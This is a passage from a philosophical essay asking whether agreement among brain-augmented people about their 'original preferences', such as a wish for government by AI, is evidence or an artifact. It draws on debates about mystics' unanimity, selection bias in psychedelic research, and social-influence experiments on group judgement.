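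Deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease and some psychiatric conditions, is the closest existing equivalent to the implant in the example. In one Dutch case, a man who received it for obsessive-compulsive disorder developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music that faded when the stimulator was off. Clinicians and ethicists dispute how common such changes are. Much of the evidence comes from individual cases, and in Parkinson's disease, the illness and changes in medication can also affect what patients want.

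Even if changes like this were common, they wouldn't necessarily make patients agree. We wouldn't expect twelve people with electrodes all to become Johnny Cash fans. Stimulation would produce a shared artifact only if it changed people's preferences in the same direction, which is a stronger claim than that it changes them at all.

### From mild methods to strong ones

How far any of this applies to strong augmentation is uncertain. The geometric patterns depend on a part of the brain that is laid out much the same way in everyone, and preferences may have no comparable structure. If they don't, a stronger method might change people more while making them less alike. But psychedelics wear off within hours, and users then have months to reconsider the experience with something like their ordinary brain. The user of a permanent implant would never get that chance, so even a weak influence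 on content could have longer to take effect.

Higher confidence would be welcome if accuracy rose with it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for people who expect an idea to work only when it does, and augmentation might produce them. The anagram experiments are a reason to test this rather than assume it, because they show that a claim can feel true for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. Nobody knows whether much smarter people would be better at noticing when this happens, or would just find more convincing reasons for whatever felt right.

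Openness to suggestion is the hardest of the three to predict. Augmented people might be better at spotting weak arguments, and so harder to influence. But LSD affects suggestibility by changing brain state rather than through bad reasoning, and an implant could do the same. The people around them at the time would then matter, and a programme that augments people to work on AI alignment would probably surround them with staff who already have strong opinions about whether an AI should run the government.

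## The argument from agreement among mystics

Mystics report experiences in which the world no longer seems made up of separate things and they no longer seem separate from it. Many prepare by fasting, meditating or controlling their breathing, and afterward they are certain that they perceived something real. Outsiders can't check this for themselves without going through something similar. Philosophers have long debated whether the mystics' agreement should persuade anyone else, and much of their debate applies to implant users who agree about their original preferences.

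The case for the mystics is known as the argument from unanimity. C. D. Broad (1953), in *Religion, Philosophy and Psychical Research*, gave a careful version of it, although he had no religious beliefs and had never had a mystical experience. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Mystics from different places, periods and traditions have experiences with a common core, and they interpret this core in much the same way.
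2. When people agree about what they seem to perceive, we should provisionally believe them unless we have a positive reason to think they are deluded.
3. We have no such reason in the mystics' case.
4. We should therefore provisionally believe that mystics are in contact with an aspect of reality that other people don't perceive.

Broad defends the second premise by comparing mystical experience with ordinary sight. Nobody can prove that the things people agree in seeing exist independently of them, but everyone assumes they do unless there is reason for doubt, and he thinks it would be inconsistent to treat mystics differently. Implant users could ask for the same treatment, since people usually trust each other's memories. But Forgie, in *Hyper-Kantianism in Recent Discussions of Mystical Experience*, suggests that our trust in ordinary perception rests on a general picture in which our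 faculties normally register what is in front of us. Investigators have a similar picture for ordinary memory, but not yet for memory with an implant.

The first premise is also weaker for the implant users than for the mystics. Many mystics lived centuries apart and knew nothing of each other, whereas the twelve users share a method and live in the same society in the same decade.

### A weak presumption

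The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mysticism* credits William James's *The Varieties of Religious Experience* with turning philosophers' attention to mystical experiences as a possible source of knowledge. James held that these experiences rightly have authority over the people who have them, but that outsiders have no duty to accept what mystics report. He thought the mystics' agreement establishes at most a presumption in their favour, because it would be odd if such a unanimous type of experience were altogether wrong. He added that this is only an appeal to numbers, which has no logical force.

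James's claim that an appeal to numbers has no logical force seems too strong, since agreement among many witnesses is evidence when their errors are independent. He argued more convincingly that mystics agree less than they appear to. He admitted that he had exaggerated their agreement by relying on the classic texts, which religious schools had selected and preserved. Other mystics differ a great deal. Some Christian mystics were ascetics and others were self-indulgent, Indian schools disagree about whether reality is single or dual, and the great Spanish mystics mostly didn't identify God with the world.

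James also compared mystics with patients who have paranoid delusions. Like mystics, these patients hear voices, feel called to missions and find immense significance in small events, but their experiences are frightening rather than comforting. James thought that both kinds of experience come from the same part of the mind, below ordinary consciousness. If so, an experience that comes from there isn't necessarily true, and outsiders have to test what mystics report as they would test any other claim.

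### Witnesses who share a breathing exercise

In *Mysticism*, a chapter of a 1935 book, Bertrand Russell (1961) asks the reader to imagine a jury deciding whether mystics are credible witnesses. The mystics agree that the universe is an indivisible unity, that evil is an illusion and that time is unreal, but beyond this they disagree. Catholics may see the Virgin Mary, but Protestants don't. Chinese Taoist mystics conclude that all government is bad, while most European and Muslim mystics urge people to obey the authorities. The mystics are as certain where they disagree as where they agree, so some of them must be certain of something false.

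Russell then considers how mystics come to be so certain. Many recommend a physical discipline, and he thinks the best-supported one is yoga, particularly its breathing exercises. Suppose, he says, that several people tell us that breathing in a certain way will convince us that time is unreal. We try it and become convinced. Later, breathing normally again, we wonder whether to believe what we saw. We have repeated the mystics' experiment, but we have only confirmed that this way of breathing produces this conviction.

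An investigator who doubted the twelve implant users could likewise have the operation herself. If she then agreed with them, she would probably feel she had checked their claim, but she would only have added a thirteenth report from the same method.

Russell tests the claim about time by asking what would follow if it were literally true. If nothing really comes before anything else, it makes no difference whether a man with a dagger in him died of the wound or was already dead when the dagger went in. Mystics don't accept such consequences in everyday life. He concludes that when they call time unreal, they are expressing a feeling about what is important and mistaking it for a fact. Implant users could make a similar mistake. When Ana says "I always wanted this," she might be expressing how right government by AI feels to her now.

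Russell's main objection is that a mystic asks other people to change themselves, whereas a scientist who wants others to see something sets up a telescope and asks only that they have normal eyesight. From a scientific point of view, he says, we can't distinguish between someone who "eats little and sees heaven" and someone who "drinks much and sees snakes". Normal perception has to match the facts to some extent because people need it to survive, but we have no reason to expect the same of perception in abnormal states.

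This contrast is less sharp than it sounds. A cataract operation also changes the observer, and we know that patients see better afterwards because they can read signs and avoid furniture. Having no reason to expect an altered state to be accurate is different from having a reason to think it inaccurate, so the objection mainly supports suspending judgement until there is a comparable test.

### Rats, microscopes and the power of sight

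Broad also discusses heavy drinkers, who see rats and snakes whatever country they come from. He thinks we disbelieve them because anyone in the room could see real rats, and because real rats would excite dogs and leave traces such as nibbled cheese. The claims mystics agree on mostly concern the universe as a whole, so they rarely conflict with anything other people can observe. The unreality of time is an exception, but Broad suggests that mystics may perceive something about time that ordinary language can't express.

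Some claims about original preferences can be checked, like the drinkers' claims. If Ana says she had wanted government by AI for years, her friends would probably remember her saying so, and if none of them do, this counts against her report. But if she had never considered the question, we wouldn't expect any traces. Her report of what she would have wanted is as hard to contradict as the mystics' reports, but this doesn't make it more likely to be true.

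Agreement among people trained to use microscopes is much stronger evidence than agreement among mystics. Trained microscope users agree about tiny structures in cells that untrained people can't make out, and we believe them. Broad argues that we have good reason to, because the laws of optics explain why a microscope reveals small things instead of creating illusions, and because indirect methods have often confirmed what trained observers notice in other fields. He concedes that we have no comparable understanding of meditation, and that people who train in the same way would probably have similar experiences whether these were accurate or wholly delusive. Likewise, people with the same implant would probably have similar experiences whether or not these were accurate.

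His other comparison is with an imaginary race of blind people, a few of whom develop sight. The rest can't understand what the sighted people say about colour, but they can check the sighted people's predictions about what they will touch if they walk in a certain direction. When these predictions come true, it becomes reasonable to believe that the sighted people are also right about colour.

Broad wonders whether the founders of religions have passed a test of this kind, since they introduced ideals that other people later recognised as good. He respects this argument but can't say how much weight it deserves. One difficulty is that many people who now approve of those ideals grew up in societies the religions had shaped. If augmented people persuaded everyone else to share their values, that approval would be equally weak evidence that the values were good.

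### What unanimity does prove

Stace (1960), in *Mysticism and Philosophy*, accepts that mystics all over the world have similar experiences but denies that this shows they are experiencing anything real. Their agreement is good evidence that they aren't lying and that they describe their experiences correctly. Beyond that, it shows only that something in the physical or mental make-up of human beings produces these experiences. In the same way, anyone who pushes one eye to the side sees double, and people who take the drug santonin tend to see white objects as yellow.

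By the same reasoning, if the twelve implant users answered separately, their agreement would be good evidence that each of them really seems to remember, or feels sure of, having wanted government by AI. This would be worth knowing, but the investigators are asking whether the users actually wanted it.

Stace considers a reply on the mystics' behalf. We believe a reliable explorer who reports a new mountain in Antarctica, because anyone else could see it by making the journey. Similarly, perhaps anyone could see what mystics see by spending years in a monastery or practising yoga. Stace thinks this is probably true, but an experience that everyone could have may still be an illusion, since anyone could also take santonin, a drug that makes white things look yellow.

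He thinks the further requirement is order, meaning that an experience has to fit the laws that connect it with everything else. If he goes to bed in America, seems to walk through London and wakes up in America, he must have dreamed the walk, because he never crossed the Atlantic. He concludes that mystical experience is neither objective nor subjective by this standard, because pure unity has no parts that could obey or break a law.

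Preferences don't have this peculiarity. What Ana wanted was connected in many ways to what she knew, feared and chose, so investigators can check whether her report fits them. A report that clashes badly with the rest of her life is probably false. A report that fits may be true, but an intelligent person who unknowingly made up a story about herself would probably make it fit too.

### Whether mystics agree at all

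To find a common core, Stace separates experiences from interpretations. His example is a visitor to Madame Tussaud's who tries to shake hands with a wax policeman. The visitor has one visual experience, which he interprets first as a live policeman and then as a dummy. Similarly, a Christian may interpret an experience as union with God, while someone from another tradition interprets the same experience differently. After removing these interpretations, Stace finds that all mystics report a sense of oneness that feels real, blissful and sacred, and that they struggle to put into words.

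Steven Katz and Bruce Garside, whose views Forgie examines, object that a tradition shapes both a mystic's experience and the later description of it. Katz argues that the images and rituals of a Jewish mystic's upbringing define in advance what the experience will be like. If so, removing the tradition wouldn't uncover the same experience in everyone. The traditions do describe different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few classical mystics described literally merging with God, and many Buddhist traditions don't claim to experience any reality beyond the senses.

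Forgie thinks that the distinction between experience and interpretation still holds despite this objection, because people can interpret an experience in different ways however it came about. But he also sees a problem for Katz. Katz gives the example of a painter who painted some of Notre Dame's Romanesque arches as Gothic because he believed it was a Gothic cathedral. If the painter's belief was enough to make arches look Gothic to him, their looking Gothic is no reason to think that they are, even when he is looking at a real Gothic arch. Likewise, if tradition is enough to make a mystic experience God as loving, the experience is no evidence that God is loving, though God may be. If an implant were enough to make Ana report a preference, her report would be no evidence that she had it, even if she did.

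The dispute also shows how much a finding of agreement can depend on the investigator. Suppose Ana says she used to want fairer decisions, Ben says he was tired of politicians, and a third user says she wanted lower taxes. An investigator could treat these as three interpretations of one underlying wish for government by AI and record unanimous agreement, although none of the three mentioned AI.

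### If only augmented people can reach the answer

Critics of mysticism have often pointed out that many saints and founders of religions were physically weak or had nervous symptoms, which might have caused delusions. Broad replies that if part of reality is hidden from people in everyday life, a person might have to be "slightly 'cracked'" to perceive it. Someone who perceived two worlds would probably also behave oddly in the one everybody else lives in. We should therefore expect mystics to be somewhat abnormal even if they are right.

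A defender of the implant users could similarly argue that ordinary people may deceive themselves too much, or think too slowly, to work out what they really want. If it takes an implant to do this, unaugmented people's disagreement proves little, just as blind people's inability to see colours is no evidence against colour. The idea is somewhat plausible. A man may realise at forty that he misbehaved at school because he wanted his father's attention, which he couldn't have explained at the time.

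The reply does show that investigators can't assume a conclusion is an artifact just because the method alters the brain and only its users accept the conclusion. Unaugmented people's rejection of the panel's answer isn't evidence about the implant if they would be just as likely to reject it whether the implant gave its users access to their original preferences or misled them.

But the reply doesn't turn the panel's agreement into evidence. Broad supposes that part of reality is hidden, and shows that the mystics' oddities are compatible with this. Unanimity among implant users is similarly compatible with access to their original preferences, but it is just as compatible with an artifact of the implant. We can't use the reply to decide who is right, because people who are wrong can give it too. A drinker could claim that people have to drink heavily to see the rats, and one of James's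 paranoid patients could say that nobody else is sensitive enough to notice the conspiracy.

If unaugmented people can't judge what Ana originally wanted, they can't confirm her report either. So the defender can't dismiss the friends who contradict her while citing the ones who back her up.

The reply is harder to apply to original preferences than to a hidden part of reality, because the preferences belonged to somebody who wasn't augmented. Ana could act on hers before the operation, and other people could watch her do it. The defender must therefore mean wishes that never showed in her behavior, or conclusions that she would have reached by thinking longer or better than she could at the time. If she needed the implant to reach a conclusion, it is doubtful that the conclusion was her *original* preference. It may be only what the augmented Ana prefers. Insisting that only augmented people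 could have worked out the answer therefore weakens the case for attributing it to the people they used to be.

### What would break the tie

Broad's comparisons suggest two ways to tell whether an augmentation gives people access to something real or produces an artifact. One is for augmented people to succeed at something that others can check, as sighted people do when they correctly predict what the blind will touch. Ana might correctly describe what she wanted in letters that she wrote years ago and hasn't seen since. This would mean little if her friends could guess the contents equally well, because the blind have reason to trust the sighted only if the sighted know more than the blind could have found out for themselves. Ana would also have to succeed in the same state in which she makes the claims that nobody can check. If the implant had several settings, a good record on one wouldn't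 show that the others were reliable.

Even then, there would be a gap between remembering an old letter and working out what one would have thought about a question that had never come up. Broad says that correct predictions about touch wouldn't prove that the sighted people are right about colour, only that it would be reasonable to think they probably are. This inference is fairly safe because they learn about both by looking at the same objects. Remembering the letter and answering the new question are less closely related than that.

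The other way is to explain how the method gives access, as optics explains how a microscope does. Neuroscientists might discover that the implant helps its users retrieve memories from before the operation without altering them. Or they might discover that it makes any idea feel familiar, which would explain the agreement even if nobody had remembered anything, much as the layout of the visual cortex explains why people on drugs see the same spirals. The first discovery would support Ana's memories of what she had wanted, but it would give much less support to her opinion of what she would have wanted, since she has no memory of that to retrieve.

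## Agreement produced by selection and by mutual influence

Even if neuroscientists showed that the implant leaves old memories intact, its twelve users might agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. The programme might have chosen people who were alike, or the users might have persuaded each other. Both could happen with a working implant, so testing the implant wouldn't reveal either.

How selection affects the evidence depends on what the programme selects for. If it recruits only people who already trusted machines, all twelve may truthfully report that they had wanted government by AI, and investigators go wrong only if they conclude that people in general wanted it. But if the programme discards answers that its staff find implausible, agreement among the remaining answers doesn't show that the participants are right even about themselves.

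### Who volunteers

Psychedelic research gives some idea of how unusual volunteers can be. *Selection Bias in Psychedelic Research* (Bendz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) compared 583 psychedelic enthusiasts with 599 users from a general online sample. The enthusiasts reported a greater benefit to their quality of life, with an effect size of 0.84. If both groups' answers follow bell curves with the same spread, a random enthusiast would report a greater benefit than a random user from the general sample about 72% of the time.

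The enthusiasts were also more open to experience, more extraverted and more agreeable. But the sample someone came from predicted their reported benefit better than their personality, motives or the setting in which they took the drug did. Correcting for the traits that researchers measure may therefore leave much of the bias. Some people presumably became enthusiasts because the drug had helped them, so the comparison doesn't show that they were different beforehand.

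Studies of people who haven't yet joined a trial avoid that problem. *Treatment Expectation is the Strongest Predictor of Willingness to Participate* surveyed 988 patients with chronic pain and found that those more open to experience were more willing to join a psychedelic trial. The researchers asked 235 of them further questions, including what they expected from the treatment. After controlling for the other factors, only negative expectations predicted willingness, and people who had them were less willing to join. Lee, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Preference Assessment for the Psilocybin for Enhanced Analgesia*, asked 26 pain patients about a planned psilocybin trial. Of the 20 who were willing to join, 15 had used psychedelics before, and none of the other six had. The sample is tiny, and people don't always do what they say they would.

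The people who do join seem similar to one another. *Motivation and retrospective appraisal of psychedelic study participation* (Ley, Liechti and colleagues, 2025) found that 94 of 151 healthy volunteers in six Basel trials had used psychedelics before, and 81% said they signed up partly out of interest in or curiosity about the drugs. About 14% of American adults have ever taken a psychedelic, but the comparison is rough because the Basel volunteers were mostly Swiss and German. The problem isn't limited to psychedelics. *Personality vulnerabilities and adverse event reporting in phase 1 clinical studies* reports that healthy people who volunteer for early drug trials tend to be less neurotic, more extraverted and more open to experience than the public.

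A programme's advertising also affects who applies. *Self-selection biases in psychological studies* describes an experiment by Carnahan and McFarland, who invited students to join either "a psychological study of prison life" or a psychological study. The prison advert attracted people who were more aggressive, authoritarian and narcissistic. An advert for an implant that would help its users save humanity from AI would presumably attract people with strong views about AI.

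None of these studies involved brain surgery on healthy people, which would probably deter many more people than a dose of psilocybin would. Those who value staying as they are would be especially likely to decline surgery. A panel of implant users would not include these people, even though their preferences are part of what humans originally wanted.

### Who gets in and who stays

Proposals for augmentation usually add deliberate selection of participants. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests choosing people with long prosocial careers, strong introspection, signs of empathy, and good references from friends and relatives. A commenter suggests also looking for people who have kept promises that required great personal sacrifice. Someone replying agrees but admits to having no principled way to select for this.

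These are sensible qualities to look for in someone about to become very powerful. But people who have spent twenty years in charity work probably didn't want quite the same things as everyone else. Choosing them makes the panel safer but makes its agreement weaker evidence about humanity. The problem is smaller if each of them reports only on their own past, and smaller still if the question is unrelated to the qualities they were chosen for. Views about who should hold power are probably related to those qualities.

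Researchers' entry requirements can also make participants more alike. *Quantitative natural language processing markers of psychoactive drug effects* reviews studies of how drugs change people's speech, nine of which accepted only people who had already used the drug or a related one. This requirement may protect newcomers from a frightening experience, but it also excludes anyone who tried the drug once and disliked it enough to stop.

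People can also leave after the method has begun to affect them. If the implant made its users friendlier to machines, those who found this intrusive might have the implant removed, while those who had always liked machines would hardly notice and would keep it. A year later, the investigators would find the remaining users content and agreed that the implant hasn't changed what they want. They would be missing the valuable testimony of the people who left, who had noticed a change.

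The evidence that bad experiences drive people out of studies is weaker than one might expect. *Sustained, Multifaceted Improvements in Mental Well-Being Following Psychedelic Experiences* had only 64 people left at its final survey after two years. It checked whether people who had difficult experiences, or whose well-being declined, were more likely to drop out, and describes the results as reassuring. *Baseline Mood and “Relational Triad” Predict Acute Qualities of Psychedelic Experience* lost 275 of its 654 participants between the first survey and the one just after they took the drug. An earlier analysis of the same people found that personality and demographics predicted dropout better than the quality of the experience did. This makes estimates of whether the drug helps people more trustworthy, but when dropout depends on personality, the people who remain can still be more alike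 than the original group.

Much of the selection may happen before researchers start counting participants. *Naturalistic psilocybin use is associated with persisting improvements in mental health* lost over nine-tenths of its participants by the final survey, yet the share who had used psychedelics before stayed at 86–87%, because nearly everyone who signed up already had. Similarly, a low dropout rate from an augmentation programme would be poor evidence that its members were typical.

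### Shared donors and shared scores

Genetic methods select among embryos instead of adults, which adds two sources of similarity. The embryos may all come from a small group of egg and sperm donors, so the resulting people would be related, or at least descend from donors whom the programme chose for the same qualities. The programme would also rank or edit the embryos using the same *polygenic score*, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants on a trait such as intelligence.

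Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* estimates how strong this selection could be. Existing scores explain more than 12% of the variation in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is at least a third. Selecting a genome ten standard deviations above average on such a score should raise IQ by more than three standard deviations, or about 50 points.

The same calculation applies to any other trait correlated with the score. Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.1 with how readily people defer to experts. Researchers might ignore this correlation in ordinary people, where it explains only 1% of the variation. But selecting genomes that score ten standard deviations above the mean would raise average deference by 0.1 × 10, or one standard deviation. If deference varied as much among the selected people as it does among everyone else, about 84% of them would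 be more deferential than the average person is now.

This assumes that a relationship found among ordinary people would continue far beyond their range, and nobody knows whether it would. If it did, a single score would be a shared artifact as well as a method of selection. Choosing donors from many countries would make the seed population more varied, but it wouldn't help with this if the programme still ranked all their embryos by the same score.

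### Whose reports count

The last stage of selection comes after people have answered. The programme's staff have to decide which reports are authentic, since a few users may be confused, joking or unwell. Suppose that out of 100 augmented people, 60 report that they had wanted X and 40 that they had wanted Y. The staff count only the reports that sound authentic to them, and they accept 90% of the X reports but only 20% of the Y reports. This leaves 54 reports of X and 8 of Y, so 87% of the counted reports agree on X.

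About one in five panels of twelve drawn from a large pool with these proportions will be unanimous for X. Without the screen, about one in 460 would be.

This can happen even when the staff sincerely believe that the implant reveals what people always wanted. They see Ana as a successful patient when she says she finally understands her old self, but if another user says the implant has made him want things he never used to want, they assume he is still adjusting and ask him to come back in six months. William James had a similar worry about the mystical texts he relied on, noting that religious schools had selected them.

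If investigators know how many reports the staff rejected and what those reports said, they can correct for the screening by adding them back. If they know only the acceptance rates, they have to discount the agreement. Suppose people are right four times in five about whether a common preference is X or Y. An unscreened report of X has a likelihood ratio of 4, but a report of X from somebody who passed the screen has a ratio of only about 1.8, because the screen would have removed most reports of Y. If the screen let no Y reports through, the ratio would be 1, and agreement among those who passed would provide no evidence for X, however many there were.

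Mild selection at several stages can skew a group as much as one strict screen. Suppose 60% of the initial pool would report X and 40% would report Y, and that volunteering, admission, tolerance of the implant and the final screen each keep the X group at one and a half times the rate of the Y group. Of those who remain, 88% report X. Staff at any one stage might notice nothing odd, because each stage adds only a modest imbalance.

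### What happens when people see each other's answers

The twelve users will probably know each other. They may share a clinic, a support group and an employer, and may be the only people who understand what the others are going through. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes two reasons why people in such a position conform, which are that they may think others know better or may feel uncomfortable standing out. In the second case, their reports would agree even if their private beliefs differed.

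In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy, and had them answer each question five times. Between rounds, the students saw either no one else's answers, the average estimate of their group of twelve, or every member's estimate, depending on the question. When they saw the average or the individual estimates, their own estimates moved closer together, but the group did not become correspondingly more accurate. The true value tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, and the students grew more confident.

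*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains why mutual influence is dangerous when a crowd starts out biased. People shift towards the most common answers, so their estimates cluster more tightly around the biased value.

In other experiments, influence helped. In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola studied 1,360 people online, in groups of 40. In some groups, each person saw the average answer of four others, so everyone had equal influence. In other groups, everyone saw one person's answer. Where influence was equal, the group's average became more accurate, because people whose first guesses were good tended to revise them less and the average shifted towards their guesses. Where everyone saw one person's answer, the average moved towards that answer, and became more or less accurate depending on whether the answer lay in the direction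 of the truth.

This improvement depends on accurate people being harder to persuade. An augmentation method that made its users equally sure of all their beliefs would remove that advantage, because inaccurate users would be just as stubborn as accurate ones.

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 5,180 people in an auditorium answered eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five to discuss four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Afterwards, they answered all eight again on their own.

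Averaging four group answers gave 49% less error than averaging the first answers of 1,400 individuals. Discussion seems to have caused the improvement, because on questions people hadn't discussed, averaging their second answers was less than 3% more accurate than averaging their first. In a smaller laboratory version with 100 people, participants said they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together. Seven simple rules for combining the first answers, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, couldn't reproduce the groups' accuracy.

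But most of the benefit came from combining separate groups. A single group's answer was no more accurate than the average of five first guesses. Discussion made answers more alike within each group but less alike between groups, so different groups made different mistakes that could cancel out. Choosing people from different groups reduced the error by a further 26%, on average, compared with choosing the same number from fewer groups.

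Twelve implant users who have spent a year talking to each other are like one of these groups rather than the whole auditorium. Their discussions may have made each of them wiser, but the experiment is no reason to treat their consensus as better evidence than twelve private answers would have been.

### Why the results differ

The students in Zurich saw only numbers, whereas the people in the auditorium could explain their reasoning. A number shows that someone disagrees but not why, so people can only move towards it or ignore it. If someone in the group remembers that the Eiffel Tower is about as tall as an eighty-storey building, the others can use that fact in their own estimates.

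Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, offer an explanation that also covers experiments where people exchange only numbers. They reanalysed four earlier experiments, with 2,885 participants in 99 groups, and found that the effect of influence depends on two things together: how unequal it is, and how people's first guesses are distributed. In their model, a share ω of the group's final answer comes from one influential person, and the rest comes from the average:

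group's answer = ω × leader's first guess + (1 − ω) × average first guess

When a few first guesses are wildly high, giving one person more influence tends to help. Suppose five people guess that a jar holds 90, 100, 110, 120 and 5,000 sweets, and the right number is 105. Their average is 1,084, which is worse than four of the five guesses, so a group that follows one member at random will usually do better than a group that averages. When the first guesses include no extreme values, unequal influence tends to hurt, because the group loses the benefit of averaging and gains little.

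Most of the tasks in the four experiments produced lopsided guesses, but questions about original preferences often wouldn't. Nobody can answer 5,000 on a scale from 0 to 100 for freedom against safety, and a yes-or-no question has no extreme answers. So this reason for welcoming an influential member would mostly not apply to the panel. Almaatouq and colleagues studied only numerical estimates with a known correct answer, so we can't be sure that their findings carry over.

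*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Becker and colleagues in which social influence made people more accurate and less polarised despite their political biases. But discussion can correct a mistake only if somebody has the relevant knowledge or can spot a flaw in the reasoning. If the question is what humans in general wanted, one of the twelve might well remember a survey or historical episode the others had overlooked. But Ana has no memories of what Ben wanted last year, and he may give up a correct memory because eleven articulate friends find it surprising.

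### Opinion leaders

An *opinion leader* is someone whose judgement others tend to adopt. In 1994, the philosopher David Estlund argued that opinion leaders don't necessarily violate the independence premise of Condorcet's theorem. He showed that, under some conditions, people who defer to a leader become more competent without losing their independence, so the majority becomes more competent too. A leader can influence people without making their errors related. For example, a teacher who shows a class how to check its arithmetic influences every pupil, but the pupils' remaining mistakes may still be unrelated.

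*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) calculates how much correlation copying a leader's answer produces in a standard model. Each follower adopts the leader's answer with probability π and otherwise uses their own judgement. If the leader and the followers are equally likely to be right, the correlation between any two followers' answers is π². The probability is squared because two followers share the leader's error only if both copy it.

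The table applies this to a panel of twelve followers who, like the leader, are each right 80% of the time about a common preference. It assumes there is no artifact and that their own judgements are independent.

| Chance of copying the leader (π) | Correlation (π²) | Effective number of judges | Likelihood ratio if all twelve report X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | about 17 million |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 8.3 | about 105,000 |
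| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.2 | about 520 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.5 | about 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Only very strong influence makes agreement worthless as evidence. Twelve matching reports are still excellent evidence when people copy the leader half the time and use their own judgement otherwise, but a 10% chance of an artifact that makes everyone report X reduces the ratio to 1.6. So a panel whose members sometimes defer to a colleague is much less worrying than one whose members share a method that might have misled them all.

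When the leader is wrong, each follower is right with probability (1 − π) × 0.8, which falls below one half once π exceeds 0.375. The majority of a very large panel is then wrong whenever the leader is, so a panel of thousands is only as reliable as its leader. If π is below 0.375, enough people think for themselves to outvote the leader's mistakes. The correlation at this threshold is 0.375², or about 0.14, which is the limit that Cantelli's inequality gave for people who are right 80% of the time.

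Karge shows that the covariance between two followers' answers (their correlation before adjusting for how much each answer varies) depends only on how often they copy the leader and how reliable the leader is. So if augmentation made followers better at judging for themselves but no less deferential, they would still share as many of the leader's mistakes.

A group can come to follow a leader without appointing one. Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, observed how 59 people revised their answers after seeing another person's opinion and how confident that person was. When they used these observations to simulate larger groups, a single very confident member could pull the others towards one opinion. If one user's implant raised confidence more than the other users' implants did, that user might become the panel's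 leader without knowing more than the others.

### Trainers, vocabulary and linked brains

A new implant user would need help making sense of unfamiliar thoughts and feelings. If the same trainer helps all twelve, she can act as an opinion leader without belonging to the panel or answering the question. Suppose she tells each of them that a sudden sense of certainty is usually an old wish coming to the surface. When they later feel certain about the idea of government by AI, all twelve may conclude that they always wanted it. Asking them before they had met each other wouldn't prevent this, because the trainer would already have influenced them.

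Trainers also teach users a shared vocabulary. Users might learn to call some feelings "deep" and others "residual", and would then give similar answers when an investigator asks about their deep preferences. But one user might mean a preference she has had since childhood, and another might mean one that feels important now. Banning the shared terms wouldn't necessarily help, since users may be unable to describe what has happened to them without them. Still, if users can't explain in ordinary words what they agree about, investigators can't tell whether they mean the same thing.

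Direct links between brains would be harder to deal with. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* includes a proposal to connect two people's brains through thousands of electrodes in each. He thinks this could be faster and carry more information than speech, and might give each person access to activity in the other's brain that neither could put into words. It might also need only about a hundredth as many connections as linking distant areas within one brain, so he expects it to become feasible fairly soon.

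Conversation alone can mix up people's memories. In a 2003 experiment, Fiona Gabbert and colleagues showed pairs of people an event filmed from two different angles, letting them believe they had both watched the same film. After discussing it, most of them reported at least one detail that only their partner could have seen. Their partners had to say something to pass on these details, and an investigator could have recorded it. But if Ana's feeling of having wanted government by AI reached Ben through a wire, he might experience it as his own memory, and no transcript would show where it came from.

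The opinion-leader model assumes that each person has their own judgement to fall back on, but two people who have been linked for years might not. Neither could then reliably say who had influenced whom. Unless investigators have good reason to think otherwise, they should probably count two matching reports from such a pair as little more than one.

### Whether followers add evidence

Suppose Ana is the first to say that she and the others had all wanted government by AI, and eleven people then agree because they trust her. Philosophers disagree about whether their agreement adds any evidence for her claim.

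Alvin Goldman argued in 2001 that followers who would accept whatever their leader said add no evidence beyond the leader's own opinion. He imagined a guru with slavish followers. Once we know what the guru believes, his followers are equally likely to agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, however many of them there are. Goldman allowed that followers do add evidence if they are more likely to agree with their leader when the leader is right.

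David Coady replied that people usually choose whom to follow. If they are good at recognising reliable people, their choice of a leader is evidence that the leader is reliable, even if they then believe everything the leader says.

Suppose the investigators don't know whether Ana is a good guide, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. If they think both equally likely, and start at even odds on X, her report that X is true makes X 70% probable. Ben knows her better. He would follow a good guide 80% of the time and a poor one 20% of the time. If he follows her, the investigators should become 80% confident that she is a good guide, which raises the probability of X to 82%.

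Further followers who had each judged Ana separately would raise the probability of X more, but never above 90%, because even a good guide is wrong one time in ten. Their agreement supports X only by giving evidence that Ana is reliable. If the investigators already knew how reliable she was, these followers would add nothing, as Goldman's argument implies.

Jennifer Lackey objects that depending on somebody for a belief needn't mean accepting it blindly. A person can rely on an expert and still watch for signs that the expert is confused, biased or wrong about a particular point. Suppose Ben would agree with Ana 95% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong, because he sometimes notices a mistake. His agreement then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.2. But ten people who checked her independently and about equally well would together provide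 a ratio of about 5.6, more than one ordinary independent report would. Because they are checking the claim itself, Ana's overall reliability doesn't limit how much they can add.

Goldman's argument still works for people who merely echo, and both replies depend on followers having some ability that echoing doesn't require. So how much the eleven add is partly an empirical question. Investigators could check whether the eleven have ever rejected something Ana said, and whether they rejected her mistakes more often than her correct claims.

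The implant could impair its users' ability to judge whom to trust. Ben chose to trust Ana after his operation, so he judged her with a brain that the implant had already changed. If the implant makes its users admire anyone who speaks with certainty, all eleven might pick the same bad guide, and their separate decisions to follow her would be very weak evidence that she is right. Ben's opinion of Ana would be stronger evidence if he had formed it before either of them had the implant, although it would then be about Ana as she was before her operation.

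## Using different augmentation methods

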